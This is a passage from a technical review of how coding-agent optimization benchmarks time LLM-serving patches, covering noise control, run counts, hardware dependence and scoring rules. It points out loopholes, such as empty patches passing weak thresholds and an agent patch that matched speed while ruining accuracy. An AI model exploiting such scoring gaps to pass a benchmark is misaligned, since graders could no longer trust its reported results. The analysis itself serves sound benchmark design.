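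This error is probably small for most single-GPU tasks. The 146 requests per second amount to about 29,000 output tokens per second, and Patil's H100 peaked at about 7,600 with an 8-billion-parameter model. But the eight-GPU machine in Chen's tests produced over 100,000. A slow CPU also lowers the maximum request rate. On a cheap cloud machine with two shared virtual CPUs, InferenceX reached only 39 requests per second, or about 7,700 output tokens per second, about the same as the H100's peak. ISO-Bench limits each container to eight CPUs, and a load generator inside the container would share them with the server.

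An overloaded tool can also make a real speedup look smaller. If a patch cuts TTFT from 100 milliseconds to 80 and the tool adds 50 milliseconds to both measurements, the measured speedup is 1.15 instead of 1.25. Graders can catch this by comparing the requested rate with the actual sending rate. Chandrasekar and Kramberger also check the delay between each request's planned and actual sending times, and want its 99th percentile to be below one millisecond.

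### A measuring procedure

These studies suggest a procedure for comparing a patch with its baseline.

1. Keep everything but the patch the same: the machine, GPU driver, software versions, model weights and server options. The experiments in *When Does Decomposition Help?* (2026), a study of SGLang configurations, replayed identical prompts at identical arrival times for every system. Output lengths should be fixed too. Bhimani and colleagues did this by making the server ignore the model's signal to stop.

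2. Choose a load that suits the measure. At one request per second, Patil's server produced about 255 tokens per second because each answer had 256 tokens, and no patch could have raised that. Throughput tests need enough requests to keep the server full, while TTFT is best measured well below that point. If the queue is still growing when the test ends, the latency mostly reflects how long the test ran.

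3. Start a fresh server for each run and warm it up before timing anything. Bhimani and colleagues warmed up for at least two minutes and then measured for at least ten. They turned prefix caching off and gave every prompt a unique beginning. When prefix caching is what the patch improves, the grader should leave it on and make sure that both versions start with the same cache contents.

4. Alternate the two versions on one machine, for example baseline, patch, patch, baseline. Suppose the machine gets 1% slower with each run. Four baseline runs followed by four patch runs would make the patch look 4% slower, whereas two rounds of the alternating order cancel the drift.

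5. Repeat the whole launch. Five hundred requests to one server are still a single launch, and if that launch is slow, most of them will be slow. Two of the outliers that Bhimani and colleagues found came from the same launch.

6. Report the speedup with an interval, and publish the individual runs. A grader who discards a slow run of the patch should apply the same rule to the baseline.

For throughput, the interval is easiest to calculate with logarithms, which turn a ratio into a difference:

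ln(speedup) = mean of ln(patched throughput) − mean of ln(baseline throughput)

standard error = √(s₁² ÷ n₁ + s₂² ÷ n₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the log throughputs, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. When noise is small, these standard deviations are close to the CVs. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, or 2.3 with five runs each. Exponentiating both ends gives an interval for the speedup.

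It is also sensible to time the baseline against itself under the same procedure, much like the no-op control that Williams and colleagues use.

### How many runs a small gain needs

Suppose each run has a coefficient of variation of 3%. This figure has to come from earlier tests, since noise can't be estimated from a single run of each version. With one run of each version, the standard error of the speedup is √(3² + 3²) = 4.2%, and the 95% interval is about ±8%. With five runs each, the standard error falls to 1.9% and the interval to about ±4%. A measured speedup of 1.06 would then have an interval from about 1.02 to 1.10.

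Detecting a small gain reliably takes many more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of size d with noise σ, at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ ÷ d)²

runs. For a 2% gain and 3% noise, that gives 35.3, so 36 runs each. The table applies the same formula to other cases.

| Noise per run (CV) | Runs each for a 2% gain | For a 5% gain | For a 10% gain |
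|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3% | 36 | 6 | 2 |
| 9% | 318 | 51 | 13 |

The smallest entries hold only if the noise is already known, so three to five runs are a safer minimum. The 9% row is close to what Patil found for median TTFT near saturation.

Reducing noise takes less GPU time than adding runs, because halving the noise cuts the number of runs needed by three quarters. At the timings that Bhimani and colleagues used, a run takes at least 12.5 minutes, so 36 runs of each version would occupy a GPU for at least 15 hours. ISO-Bench's main results cover four agent configurations on every task, or 216 attempts, and testing them all this way would take at least 3,200 GPU-hours.

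Nangia and colleagues instead treat any difference of up to 5% between an agent's patch and the engineers' as noise. They do not report uncertainty intervals or how many times they ran each benchmark. If they ran each version once, the measured difference between two equally fast patches would stay within 5% in 95% of comparisons only if the CV were below about 1.8%. At a CV of 3%, about one such comparison in four would exceed 5%.

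The measurements by Bhimani and colleagues suggest that a 5% band is wider than many throughput tests need. But even under careful control, a tenth of their combinations had a CV above 2.1% for throughput, and a tenth had one above 3.3% for median TTFT. Nangia and colleagues use TTFT for their serving benchmarks and throughput for the others, so they apply the same band to measures with quite different noise. It would be better to set a band for each task from repeated runs of the baseline. The choice matters less for large effects such as the 21% gain reported for the agent's patch to 98f47f2a, which would stand out even with 3% noise and single runs.

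Estimating an agent's typical speedup requires repeated attempts as well as repeated timings, because results can vary much more between attempts than between timings of the same code. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave each agent one attempt per task in *PERFOPT-Bench*, a benchmark of CPU optimization tasks, and described the resulting speedups as indicative rather than statistically precise. In a side experiment, they started the same agent twice on the same task, and the first sessions of the two runs ended with speedups of 10.76 and 7.78. Most of that gap probably comes from the agent writing different code.

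### How vLLM tracks its own speed

vLLM's developers have the same problem with every change they merge. According to the documentation for vLLM's performance dashboard, the project runs benchmarks on commits that carry two labels, "perf-benchmarks" and "ready", and again when a pull request is merged. The results go to a public dashboard. A separate job runs every four hours on a fixed list of models and several types of GPU, and it tests serving, throughput and latency.

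A script compares two result files by calculating the ratio between them for output throughput, median TTFT and median TPOT at each load. It also finds how many simultaneous requests each version can handle within latency limits, which default to three seconds for TTFT and 100 milliseconds for TPOT. The documentation doesn't describe repeated runs or uncertainty intervals for these ratios.

The regular schedule partly makes up for that, because a lasting change in speed shows up as a step across many results even if each one is noisy. But at one run every four hours, collecting the 36 runs in the example above would take six days on each side of the change. Other commits merged in that time could also affect the speed, so a small step in the dashboard is hard to trace to one commit. To measure a single commit's effect, a task builder still has to time it directly against its parent.

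## How the measured speedup depends on the hardware

Careful timing makes a speedup repeatable on one machine, but the same patch can give a different speedup on another. A faster GPU shortens the work that the patch leaves alone, and a different GPU may run different code. Benchmark builders have to deal with this because engineers often measured their gains on hardware that the benchmark doesn't use. For example, the vLLM contributor ZJY0516 (2025) combined two small computations into one GPU kernel. On Nvidia H20s, with the model split four ways, the contributor reported that throughput rose from 6,123 to 6,238 tokens per second, or 1.9%. The H20, made for the Chinese market, has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic throughput and slightly more memory bandwidth, so the 1.9% is weak evidence of the gain on an H100.

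### Memory bandwidth and arithmetic

A GPU has to move data and do arithmetic on it, and it can largely do both at once. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark of GPU kernels from Nvidia, calculate the shortest possible time for a piece of work from whichever takes longer:

minimum time = max(operations ÷ arithmetic throughput, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth).

One example moves about 126 megabytes and does 427 operations per byte. The B200 GPU, with a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second, could move the data in about 0.016 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes at least 0.06 milliseconds. A patch that only reduced memory traffic would not lower that 0.06-millisecond minimum.

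GPUs differ in their ratio of arithmetic throughput to memory bandwidth. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 2.04 terabytes per second of bandwidth, and the H100 at about 990 trillion operations and 3.35 terabytes per second. The H100 therefore has roughly three times the A100's arithmetic throughput but only about 60% more bandwidth. Suppose an operation moves one gigabyte of data and does 200 arithmetic operations per byte, and a patch cuts the data moved by 30% without changing the arithmetic.

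| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the arithmetic | 0.64 ms | 0.20 ms |
| Time to move the data, before and after | 0.49 → 0.34 ms | 0.30 → 0.21 ms |
| Minimum time, before and after | 0.64 → 0.64 ms | 0.30 → 0.21 ms |
| Speedup | 1.00 | 1.43 |

The patch gives a large speedup on the H100 but none on the A100, where arithmetic is the limit. A patch that reduced the arithmetic instead would help only on the A100. Real kernels don't reach these limits, so measured differences are less clear-cut.

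Clock settings can also affect the measured speedup. Lin and colleagues lock the B200's processor clock at 1,500 megahertz to make timings repeatable. A lower processor clock slows arithmetic but leaves memory about as fast as before, so it can change which of the two limits performance.

### CPU overhead and the speed of the GPU

The speedup from a patch that saves CPU time, such as commit 98f47f2a, also depends on whether the CPU and GPU work at the same time. If they run one after the other, the length of a decode step is the sum of their times. If the CPU prepares the next step while the GPU works on the current one, the step takes only as long as the slower of the two.

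Suppose a patch cuts the CPU work in each step from 5 milliseconds to 3. All the figures here are invented.

| Server | GPU work | Step before | Step after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast GPU, taking turns | 5 ms | 10 ms | 8 ms | 1.25 |
| Slower GPU, taking turns | 15 ms | 20 ms | 18 ms | 1.11 |
| Slower GPU, working at the same time | 15 ms | 15 ms | 15 ms | 1.00 |
| Very fast GPU, working at the same time | 4 ms | 5 ms | 4 ms | 1.25 |

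Saving the same 2 milliseconds gives a 25% speedup on one server and none on another. In the last row, only one of the 2 milliseconds saved reduces the measured time, because the GPU then becomes the bottleneck.

The CPU also affects the speedup. If the CPU in the first row were half as fast, the patch would cut its work from 10 milliseconds to 6 and the whole step from 15 to 11, a speedup of 1.36. Two cloud machines that both offer "one H100" can therefore give different speedups for the same patch. The 21% gain from the agent's version of 98f47f2a would probably be smaller on a slower GPU with the same CPU.

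### Kernels and number formats tied to some GPUs

In other cases the patched code never runs on the new machine. SGLang's *Qwen3 VL* guide, which covers a family of models that accept images, lists FlashAttention 3 as the default attention kernel for processing images on the A100, H100 and H200, but a different kernel on the B200 for compatibility. An improvement to how SGLang uses FlashAttention 3 for images would do nothing on a B200 with default settings. AMD has its own kernels for its Instinct GPUs, called AITER, and according to AMD's *vLLM V1 performance optimization* guide, one switch turns most of them on. A patch to a vLLM kernel that AITER replaces would have no effect while the switch is on.

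Number formats impose a stricter limit. Servers often store a model's weights in 8 or 4 bits per number instead of 16, which saves memory and lets suitable GPUs calculate faster. The H100 can do arithmetic directly in FP8, an 8-bit format, but the A100 can't. NVFP4, a 4-bit format, needs Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200, to run at full speed. Fifteen of the 235 problems in SOL-ExecBench use NVFP4, and a benchmark run only on H100s can't measure how much such kernels speed up on the Blackwell GPUs they were written for.

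### Tuning files named after a GPU

Even when the same kernel runs everywhere, its best settings may differ. vLLM's kernel for mixture-of-experts (MoE) models is a good example. These models divide some of their layers into many small networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The kernel splits the calculation into tiles, and the fastest tile size depends on the batch size, the model and the GPU. vLLM therefore keeps a collection of tuning files, with names such as

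```
E=128,N=768,device_name=NVIDIA_H200.json
```

Here E is the number of experts and N describes the size of each one. Some names also include a number format.

vLLM looks for the exact name and falls back on generic settings if it finds no match. In the forum thread *MoE config on GH200*, a user ran a model on Nvidia's GH200 and got a warning that performance "might be sub-optimal", although vLLM had a file for the H200 with the same E and N. A reply suggested that probably only the device name differed. The same warning appeared on a consumer GPU in *Config file not found Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B*, and on the B200 until danisereb (2026), in *Add Triton fused MoE config for B200 (Nemotron Nano)*, produced the missing file with vLLM's tuning script. TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own inference engine, uses a similar scheme, which nzmora-nvidia (2025) added with one file per GPU model and default tile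 sizes for the rest.

A commit that only adds a tuning file for the H200 can't speed up an H100, because vLLM never opens the file there. An agent can get a real speedup on the benchmark's H100 by writing a tuning file for that GPU, but the file wouldn't help anyone using a different one. A tuning file doesn't always help even on the GPU it was written for. When a contributor to vLLM proposed one for the A100, an automated reviewer warned that its settings for batches of 1 to 8 were slower than the defaults.

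Missing files can also distort the results of other tasks. If a new machine has no file for the model in use, its MoE layers may run slowly in both the baseline and the patched version. That makes every step longer, so a patch to another part of the server produces a smaller measured speedup.

### A gain that a user could not reproduce on an A100

The thread *Unexpected performance gap when reproducing PR #25337 benchmark results on A100 PCIe* shows how hard it is to check a published gain under different conditions. A vLLM user working on position computation for models that accept images timed the code just before and after pull request #25337. The user saw almost no change, although the benchmarks in the pull request showed clearly shorter waits.

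| | Pull request | User's test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B in FP8 |
| GPU | Not given in the thread | A100 PCIe |
| Number of prompts | 1,000 | 100 |
| Mean TTFT | 230 → 204 ms | 1,176 → 1,194 ms |
| Mean TPOT | 40.7 → 36.3 ms | 88.4 → 88.8 ms |
| Output tokens per second | 1,187 → 1,188 | 681 → 689 |

The pull request's figures give speedups of 1.13 for TTFT and 1.12 for TPOT. Throughput barely changed because requests arrived at a fixed 10 per second and the server was already keeping up with them.

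The user had switched models because the smaller one was not available on Hugging Face, and asked whether the model, the type of A100 or the benchmark settings explained the gap. The only reply, from the forum's automated assistant, attributed the gap to all three and recommended repeating the test with the original model and 1,000 prompts, but nobody confirmed the cause.

The load alone could explain much of it. All 100 requests arrived within about 10 seconds, and at one point 97 were in progress at once, so most of the TTFT was probably time spent in the queue. If the patch had saved the same 26 milliseconds as in the pull request, the user's mean TTFT would have fallen by only 2.2%, too little to detect with one run of each version. The median TTFT rose by 8%, which suggests considerable noise.

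The case therefore isn't evidence that the gain disappears on an A100. Testing that would require running the original model and workload on the A100 several times before changing anything else.

### Whether optimizations transfer

*GPU Performance Portability Needs Autotuning* (Ringlein, Parnell and Stoica, 2025) measures how well an attention kernel's settings transfer between an Nvidia A100 and an AMD MI250. The researchers found the fastest settings for each workload on each GPU, then ran the kernel with those settings on the other GPU. Performance fell by at least 20% and sometimes by a factor of ten or more, and some settings did not work at all.

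The kernel's code transferred much better than its settings. When Ringlein and colleagues left the code unchanged but searched for new settings on each GPU, the kernel ran at 78% to 230% of the speed of the attention libraries optimized for each vendor. The search took up to 24 hours per GPU.

They also compared a second kernel with vLLM's hand-written version, which engineers had developed mainly for Nvidia's A100. On the A100, the portable kernel reached 91 to 98% of the hand-written version's speed in most cases, but less on small workloads. On AMD's MI250, where vLLM uses an automatic conversion of the hand-written code, the portable kernel was more than 20% faster on average.

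These experiments cover only two kernels and two GPUs, and they compare vendors rather than successive Nvidia generations. They also time kernels in isolation, and a large change in one kernel's speed may have little effect on a whole server. But the problem probably affects many serving patches, because engineers usually set these values by hand. In the versions that Ringlein and colleagues surveyed, only 7 of vLLM's 57 kernels written in Triton, a language for GPU code, used an automatic search to set them, and none of SGLang's 13 did.

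A patch like 98f47f2a, by contrast, removes the same Python operations on every machine that uses that code, so it saves some CPU time on all of them, though the speedup varies. A benchmark builder should expect speedups from tuned GPU code to transfer worst to other hardware and those from removing unnecessary work to transfer best.

Nangia and colleagues have not tested whether agents' patches transfer to other hardware, but suggest AMD GPUs and Google's TPUs for future work. Anyone who runs such tests will need a way to combine results from several machines. *GPU Goldmines* (2026), a study of GPU code for web browsers, describes one measure from earlier research, the harmonic mean of a program's efficiency on each platform. A program with 90% efficiency on one GPU and 30% on another scores 45%, compared with an ordinary average of 60%, because the harmonic mean gives more weight to the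 lower result.

### What a single H100 leaves out

ISO-Bench runs on one H100 GPU, and Nangia and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes two techniques common in production. Tensor parallelism splits each layer of a model across several GPUs, and pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a different group of layers. Engineers working on either technique have to reduce the time GPUs spend exchanging data or waiting for one another, which isn't a problem with a single GPU.

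Williams and colleagues limited SWE-Serve to a CPU or one H100 to keep costs down and let more people run it. They dropped 14 candidates that needed Blackwell GPUs, several GPUs or several machines, and their screening had already removed changes meant only for AMD GPUs or Huawei's Ascend chips. Four SWE-Serve tasks involve distributed execution and scheduling, but three run on a CPU and one on a single GPU. Another task, on NVFP4 and DeepSeek models, also runs on a CPU. These tasks can check the code's logic, but not its speed on the hardware it is meant for.

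Much current serving work is done on the hardware that these benchmarks exclude. In August 2026, vLLM (2026) reported more than 25,000 total tokens per second per GPU for the Qwen3.5 model on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. The project used disaggregated serving, in which separate GPUs handle prefill and decode. The model's mix of attention types made this harder.

A speedup measured on one GPU may also understate how much a patch would help on several. Splitting a model across four GPUs can cut the GPU time per step by up to three quarters, but the CPU still has to prepare each step. A patch that saves CPU time could then give a larger speedup than it did on one GPU, unless the time the GPUs spend exchanging data cancels the difference.

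### Requalifying tasks for a new machine

A benchmark that moves to new hardware has to check its tasks again. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, did this for 740 CPU tasks on four types of cloud machine, and only 461 met their benchmark's original entry rule every time. For serving tasks, the procedure could look like this:

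1. Record the exact hardware and software, including the type of GPU (PCIe and SXM versions of the A100 differ), its clock settings, the CPU and the driver.

2. Check that the model fits in memory and that the server runs the code that the reference patch changes. The startup log can show which attention kernel the server chose and whether a tuning file is missing.

3. Time the baseline and the reference patch again, with the same precautions against noise, on more than one machine of the same type. *SWE-Opt* (2026), a benchmark of repository optimization, accepts only effects larger than a threshold based on variation both within and between containers, the isolated environments in which it runs the code.

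4. Reset the target and the noise band. Suppose a task required a speedup of 1.20 because the engineers' patch reached 1.25 on the old machine. If the same patch reaches only 1.11 on the new one, the old target would fail the engineers themselves.

5. Drop tasks whose gain has vanished into the noise, and publish the list. A task may still be useful on the old machine, so it shouldn't disappear from the benchmark altogether.

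6. Compare agents only on the same machine and the same tasks. Grading old patches on the new machine shows whether they transfer. Testing how well an agent optimizes for that machine takes new attempts, because the agent may have chosen its changes after measuring on the old GPU.

### The cost in GPU-hours

ISO-Bench has 54 tasks and allows two hours for each, so one agent can use up to 108 H100-hours before any grading. The four agent configurations that Nangia and colleagues tested could have used up to 432. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the maximum cost is $324 per agent and about $1,300 for all four.

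Attempts may take much less time than they are allowed. Williams and colleagues allowed 210 minutes for each attempt at a SWE-Serve task, but across nine configurations the average task took 43 minutes, including setup and grading. The language model can cost more than the GPU. Claude Opus 5 at its highest effort setting cost $17.40 per task, or about $920 for one pass through the 53 tasks.

Requalification takes about as much GPU time as grading one agent's attempts. Five runs each of the baseline and the reference patch, at 12.5 minutes per run, take about 112 GPU-hours for 54 tasks. Grading an agent's patches against the baseline with the same number of runs takes another 112 GPU-hours.

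Larger machines multiply the GPU-hours needed. On a server with eight GPUs, 54 two-hour attempts would take up to 864 GPU-hours. A single two-hour attempt using all 72 GPUs in a GB200 NVL72 rack would take 144 GPU-hours, more than an agent's entire run through ISO-Bench on one H100.

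## Turning measurements into a score

After timing the baseline, the engineers' reference patch and an agent's patch, a grader needs a rule for turning the three times into a result. ISO-Bench, GSO, SWE-fficiency, SWE-Perf and SWE-Serve all use different rules, and a patch can succeed under one and fail under another. In the formulas below, B, R and A are the times that the baseline, the reference patch and the agent's patch take for the same work.

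### Five scoring rules

ISO-Bench compares the agent's patch with the reference patch and leaves the baseline out. For serving tasks, Nangia and colleagues use TTFT as the time and calculate

difference = (R − A) ÷ R × 100%.

When a benchmark doesn't produce a TTFT, the result is the agent's throughput minus the reference throughput, divided by the reference throughput. A positive result means that the agent's patch is faster. An attempt counts as Beats if it is more than 5% better than the reference, Similar if it is within 5% either way, Worse if it is more than 5% behind, and Failed if the patch causes an error in the benchmark.

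GSO has several performance tests per task, so Shetty and colleagues first combine them. For each test they divide the reference time by the agent's time, s = R ÷ A, and then take the harmonic mean over the n tests:

S = n ÷ (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ).

The agent succeeds if S is at least 0.95 and its code passes the correctness checks. Shetty and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because, with other averages, a very large speedup on one test can hide a slowdown on another. A patch that makes one test ten times slower and another 1,000 times faster has a geometric mean speedup of 10, but a harmonic mean of about 0.2. The main score, Opt@1, is the share of tasks on which a single attempt succeeds. Opt@K is the share on which at least one of K attempts succeeds.

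Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-fficiency*, keep the ratio itself as the score for each task:

speedup ratio = (B ÷ A) ÷ (B ÷ R) = R ÷ A.

If the engineers achieved a speedup of 5 and the agent 1.2, the ratio is 0.24. A patch that fails the repository's tests gets the same ratio as unchanged code, R ÷ B. Ma and colleagues argue that the percentage of tasks solved stops distinguishing between agents once they pass most tasks, whereas a ratio can keep rising after agents outperform the engineers.

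*SWE-Perf* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures a patch's gain over the baseline. It times 20 runs of each version and discards outliers. It then shrinks all the baseline timings by 1%, 2%, 3% and so on, and checks at each step whether the baseline is still significantly slower than the patched code. It uses the Mann–Whitney test, which compares two sets of measurements by rank, with a cutoff of p < 0.1. The largest reduction that passes is the patch's gain, so noisy timings produce a lower gain than clean ones. *SWE-Perf* reports the average gain alongside the shares of patches that apply cleanly and that pass the tests. The engineers' own patches have an average gain of 10.85%.

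Three of SWE-Serve's 53 tasks have a speed requirement. For these, it uses pass/fail limits, which Williams and colleagues call calibrated performance gates. An attempt passes only if it clears the gate and every other test. SWE-Serve doesn't compare the agent's patch with the reference patch directly, so an agent gets no extra credit for going far beyond the gate.

They run the benchmark three times on each configuration. Their main score, pass@1, is the average pass rate, and pass^3 is the share of tasks solved all three times. Their 95% interval for pass@1 extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, which is too narrow because three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. The usual correction for small samples would make the interval about 2.2 times as wide.

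### One set of timings under each rule

Suppose the baseline takes 100 milliseconds and the reference patch takes 80. The table shows the scores of four correct patches, assuming noise-free timings and a hypothetical SWE-Serve gate of 92 milliseconds.

| Agent's time | ISO-Bench | GSO | SWE-fficiency | SWE-Perf | SWE-Serve gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms (no change) | −25%, Worse | Fail | 0.80 | 0% | Fail |
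| 90 ms | −12.5%, Worse | Fail | 0.89 | 9% | Pass |
| 83 ms | −3.75%, Similar | Pass | 0.96 | 16% | Pass |
| 60 ms | +25%, Beats | Pass | 1.33 | 39% | Pass |

The SWE-Perf figures are one percentage point below the true reductions because the search moves in steps of 1% and stops when the two versions tie.

ISO-Bench and GSO have almost the same threshold in this example. ISO-Bench rates a patch Similar up to 84 milliseconds, and GSO accepts anything up to 80 ÷ 0.95, or about 84.2. Reaching 95% of the engineers' speedup is easier than it sounds, since a patch at 84.2 milliseconds saves only 79% of the time the engineers saved.

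The patch at 90 milliseconds makes the server 11% faster, yet ISO-Bench classes it as Worse, as it would a patch that does nothing or one that slows the server to 150 milliseconds. Readers therefore can't tell from the class how often agents achieved a smaller gain than the engineers and how often they made the server slower.

The problem grows with the size of the engineers' gain. Suppose they had cut the time from 100 milliseconds to 10, and an agent cut it to 12. The agent would have made the code 8.3 times faster, but its result would still be rated Worse in ISO-Bench and count as a failure in GSO. SWE-fficiency would give it 0.83 and SWE-Perf 87%.

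### References with small gains

Now suppose the reference patch takes 96 milliseconds. An agent that changes nothing stays at 100 milliseconds, a difference of (96 − 100) ÷ 96 = −4.2%, meaning it is 4.2% slower than the reference. ISO-Bench's rule classes this as Similar, which counts as a success. Even a patch that slowed the server to 100.5 milliseconds would succeed. GSO's formula has the same weakness, because its threshold would be 96 ÷ 0.95, or about 101 milliseconds.

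If a rule accepts results within 5% of the reference, the reference patch has to be more than about 5% faster than the baseline, or an empty patch passes. GSO's entry rule prevents this by requiring a speedup of at least 1.2 on each selected performance test, or 1.1 for tasks with few tests. Unchanged code therefore scores at most 0.83 or 0.91, below the 0.95 needed to pass. SWE-Perf admits only tests with a gain above 5%, so it would exclude this example, where the reference patch would gain 3%.

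ISO-Bench states no minimum reference gain, and a gain can be real and reproducible but still small. Nangia and colleagues don't give the distribution of the reference gains, so readers can't tell how many of the 54 tasks an empty patch would pass. An empty patch would probably pass the guided-decoding task from commit fc542144, because its benchmark command seems not to run the changed code.

It is tempting to fix this with a better formula, such as the share of the engineers' saving that the agent achieved:

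(B − A) ÷ (B − R).

This gives 0 for unchanged code and 1 for a match with the reference, whatever the size of the gain. But because it divides by that gain, a small gain magnifies measurement noise. With 3% noise and one run of each version, the error in B − A is about 4.2 milliseconds, slightly more than the 4-millisecond gap between baseline and reference, so an empty patch could easily score 1 or −1. Changing the formula wouldn't fix this, because the noise is as large as the difference being measured.

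A task builder therefore has to exclude such tasks or measure them much more precisely. With a 5% band, a minimum reference speedup of 1.10 would leave some room for noise. The grader can also require a successful patch to come close to the reference speedup and to beat the baseline by more than the noise band.

### A language model checks where the agent made its changes

Timings alone can't show why a server became faster. An agent asked to speed up one part of the code may speed up another part instead, perhaps by accident. Nangia and colleagues therefore added a second assessment to ISO-Bench, in which Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, compared each agent's patch with the engineers' patch and labeled the target and approach of the agent's patch.

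The target label records whether the agent changed the same code as the engineers, related code in the same module or subsystem, unrelated code, or nothing relevant to performance. The approach label records whether the agent's technique was similar to the engineers', a valid alternative, a partial solution, or ineffective. Each attempt falls into one of four quadrants, based only on its target label and timing class. The counts below combine all 216 attempts by the four agent configurations.

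| | Beats or Similar | Worse or Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Same or related code | True Success: 85 | Good Intent, Bad Execution: 98 |
| Unrelated code, or no optimization | Lucky Win: 15 | Complete Failure: 18 |

Nangia and colleagues call the left column Hard Success and treat only the 85 True Successes as evidence that an agent can optimize. By that standard, 15 of the 100 successes counted from timings alone would be false.

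The second axis exposes a problem with the timing rule. An agent whose changes don't affect performance can still land within 5% of a weak reference, and the timing rule counts that as a success. The judge can then move it to Lucky Win. Nangia and colleagues describe Lucky Wins as measurable speedups from changes to the wrong code, but some of the 15 may not have been speedups, because a Similar timing doesn't require one. The judge also can't fully correct for a small reference gain. An agent that makes a useless edit to the right file gets a good target label and a Similar timing, so its attempt is classified as a True Success.

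The main objection is that the judge may penalize good engineering. Suppose the engineers shortened TTFT by rewriting a text parser, and an agent achieves the same reduction by improving the scheduler. Users would be equally happy with either patch, but the agent's would be labelled a Lucky Win. The label "valid alternative" doesn't help, because it belongs to the approach axis and the quadrants don't use it. GSO, SWE-fficiency and SWE-Serve accept any change that passes their tests.

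The better policy depends on what the score is meant to measure. ISO-Bench's prompt describes a particular bottleneck, so an agent that worked on something else didn't do what it was asked. A True Success rate is therefore a fair measure of whether an agent does assigned work, but a poor measure of whether it can make a server faster.

Comparing patches with the engineers' own also rewards copying. A model that has memorized a commit will change the right code in the right way and get full marks on the second axis. Nangia and colleagues' example of True Success is the patch for commit 98f47f2a, which reproduced an engineer's signed comment.

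Their example of a Lucky Win raises doubts about the labels. The task, from commit fe66b347, was to speed up `mamba_mixer2.py`. The agent edited that file, and its patch matched the reference for speed but ruined the model's accuracy. The judge decided that the agent had modified unrelated code, although an edit in the "same module" should be enough to count as hitting a related target. An accuracy test caught the fault and would have done so without the judge.

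Nangia and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single judge and did not check its labels against human ones. They also cite research showing that such judges tend to prefer longer answers and that misleading code comments can sway them. To address this, the paper suggests human audits and several judges. Engineers could start by labeling the 15 Lucky Wins and a sample of the other attempts without seeing the judge's answers. A profiler, which shows how long each part of a program takes, could also settle many cases by showing where the time was saved.

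### Replaying 740 reference patches

Rules that compare an agent with the engineers depend on the reference patch still giving a clear gain on the grader's machine. In their July 2026 audit, Chen and colleagues tested this for GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency. They ran all 740 reference patches three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, for 12 replays per patch. Each machine had 64 virtual CPUs and 256 gigabytes of memory. The processors were from Intel and AMD, and Google introduced the mach
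types between 2019 and 2025.

They then applied each benchmark's original rule for admitting tasks. SWE-fficiency requires the patch to reduce the runtime by more than twice the standard deviation of the patched timings. GSO and SWE-Perf require the minimum gains described above.

| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Ran properly in all 12 replays | 98 | 138 | 498 |
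| Reference faster than baseline in all 12 | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Met the original rule in all 12 | 39 | 11 | 411 |
| Median change in runtime | −54.20% | −0.03% | −56.04% |
| Median standard deviation across replays | 3.81 points | 1.41 points | 2.41 points |

Only six tasks failed to run, for reasons such as missing dependencies, an external dataset that was no longer available, and a processor instruction that one type of machine lacked.

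SWE-Perf did worst although its timings varied least. Its median reference patch changed the runtime by only 0.03%, and 101 of the 138 patches that ran had a median change between −5% and 5%. Chen and colleagues think this is probably because SWE-Perf times a repository's existing unit tests, which may hardly use the optimized code, and accepts gains just above 5%.

The selection process may have added to the problem. He et al. timed a very large number of unit tests three times each and kept those that seemed at least 30% faster. Among so many tests, some will look much faster by luck. The later check with 20 runs should remove most of these, but it allows a 10% chance of error on each test, and a difference between two machines or containers can persist through all 20 runs.

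GSO's result of 39 out of 102 is less alarming than it seems, because the reference patch was faster every time in 91 tasks. In 52 of those, the speedup fell below the required minimum on some test in at least one replay. The rule is also strict, because a task must pass all 12 replays. A task with an independent 95% chance of passing each replay would pass all 12 only 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues accept that their rule may exclude usable tasks.

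Shetty and colleagues argue that comparing agents' speedups with the engineers' makes the GSO score independent of the machine, even though raw speedups vary. The replays weaken this claim, because seven reference patches that ran properly were no faster than the baseline in at least one replay. In such a replay, unchanged code would meet the 95% threshold.

The audit covers ordinary libraries on CPUs and does not include ISO-Bench or SWE-Serve. ISO-Bench seems likely to have similar problems, because its tasks come from commits whose speedups engineers had often measured on other GPUs, and it required no minimum speedup.

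### How ten tasks can decide a ranking

A benchmark also has to combine its tasks into one score. GSO gives each task an equal vote, so one more success adds 0.98 percentage points. SWE-fficiency takes the harmonic mean of the speedup ratios over all N tasks, after raising any ratio below 0.001 to that floor:

score = N ÷ (1/ratio₁ + 1/ratio₂ + … + 1/ratio_N).

Since each ratio is R ÷ A, the score is the inverse of the average of A ÷ R. A score of 0.2 means that the agent's versions take on average five times as long as the engineers'. The score depends heavily on the worst cases. An agent that matches the engineers on two tasks and has a ratio of 0.01 on a third scores 3 ÷ 102, or about 0.03.

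A failed patch lowers the score most on tasks where the engineers achieved the largest speedups. If they achieved a speedup of 1.25, a failed patch gets a ratio of 0.8 and adds 1.25 to the sum in the denominator. If they achieved a speedup of 500, it gets a ratio of 0.002 and adds 500, or 400 times as much. Beating the engineers has a much smaller effect, since doubling their speedup reduces the sum by only 0.5 compared with matching it, and no patch can reduce the sum by more than 1.

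The floor allows a single task to add 1,000 to the denominator. An agent with one such result that matched the engineers on the other 497 tasks would score 0.33. Even if its code were much faster than theirs on those 497, its score would stay below 498 ÷ 1,000, or 0.498. This undermines Ma and colleagues' stated reason for using a ratio, which was to leave room for progress beyond the engineers.

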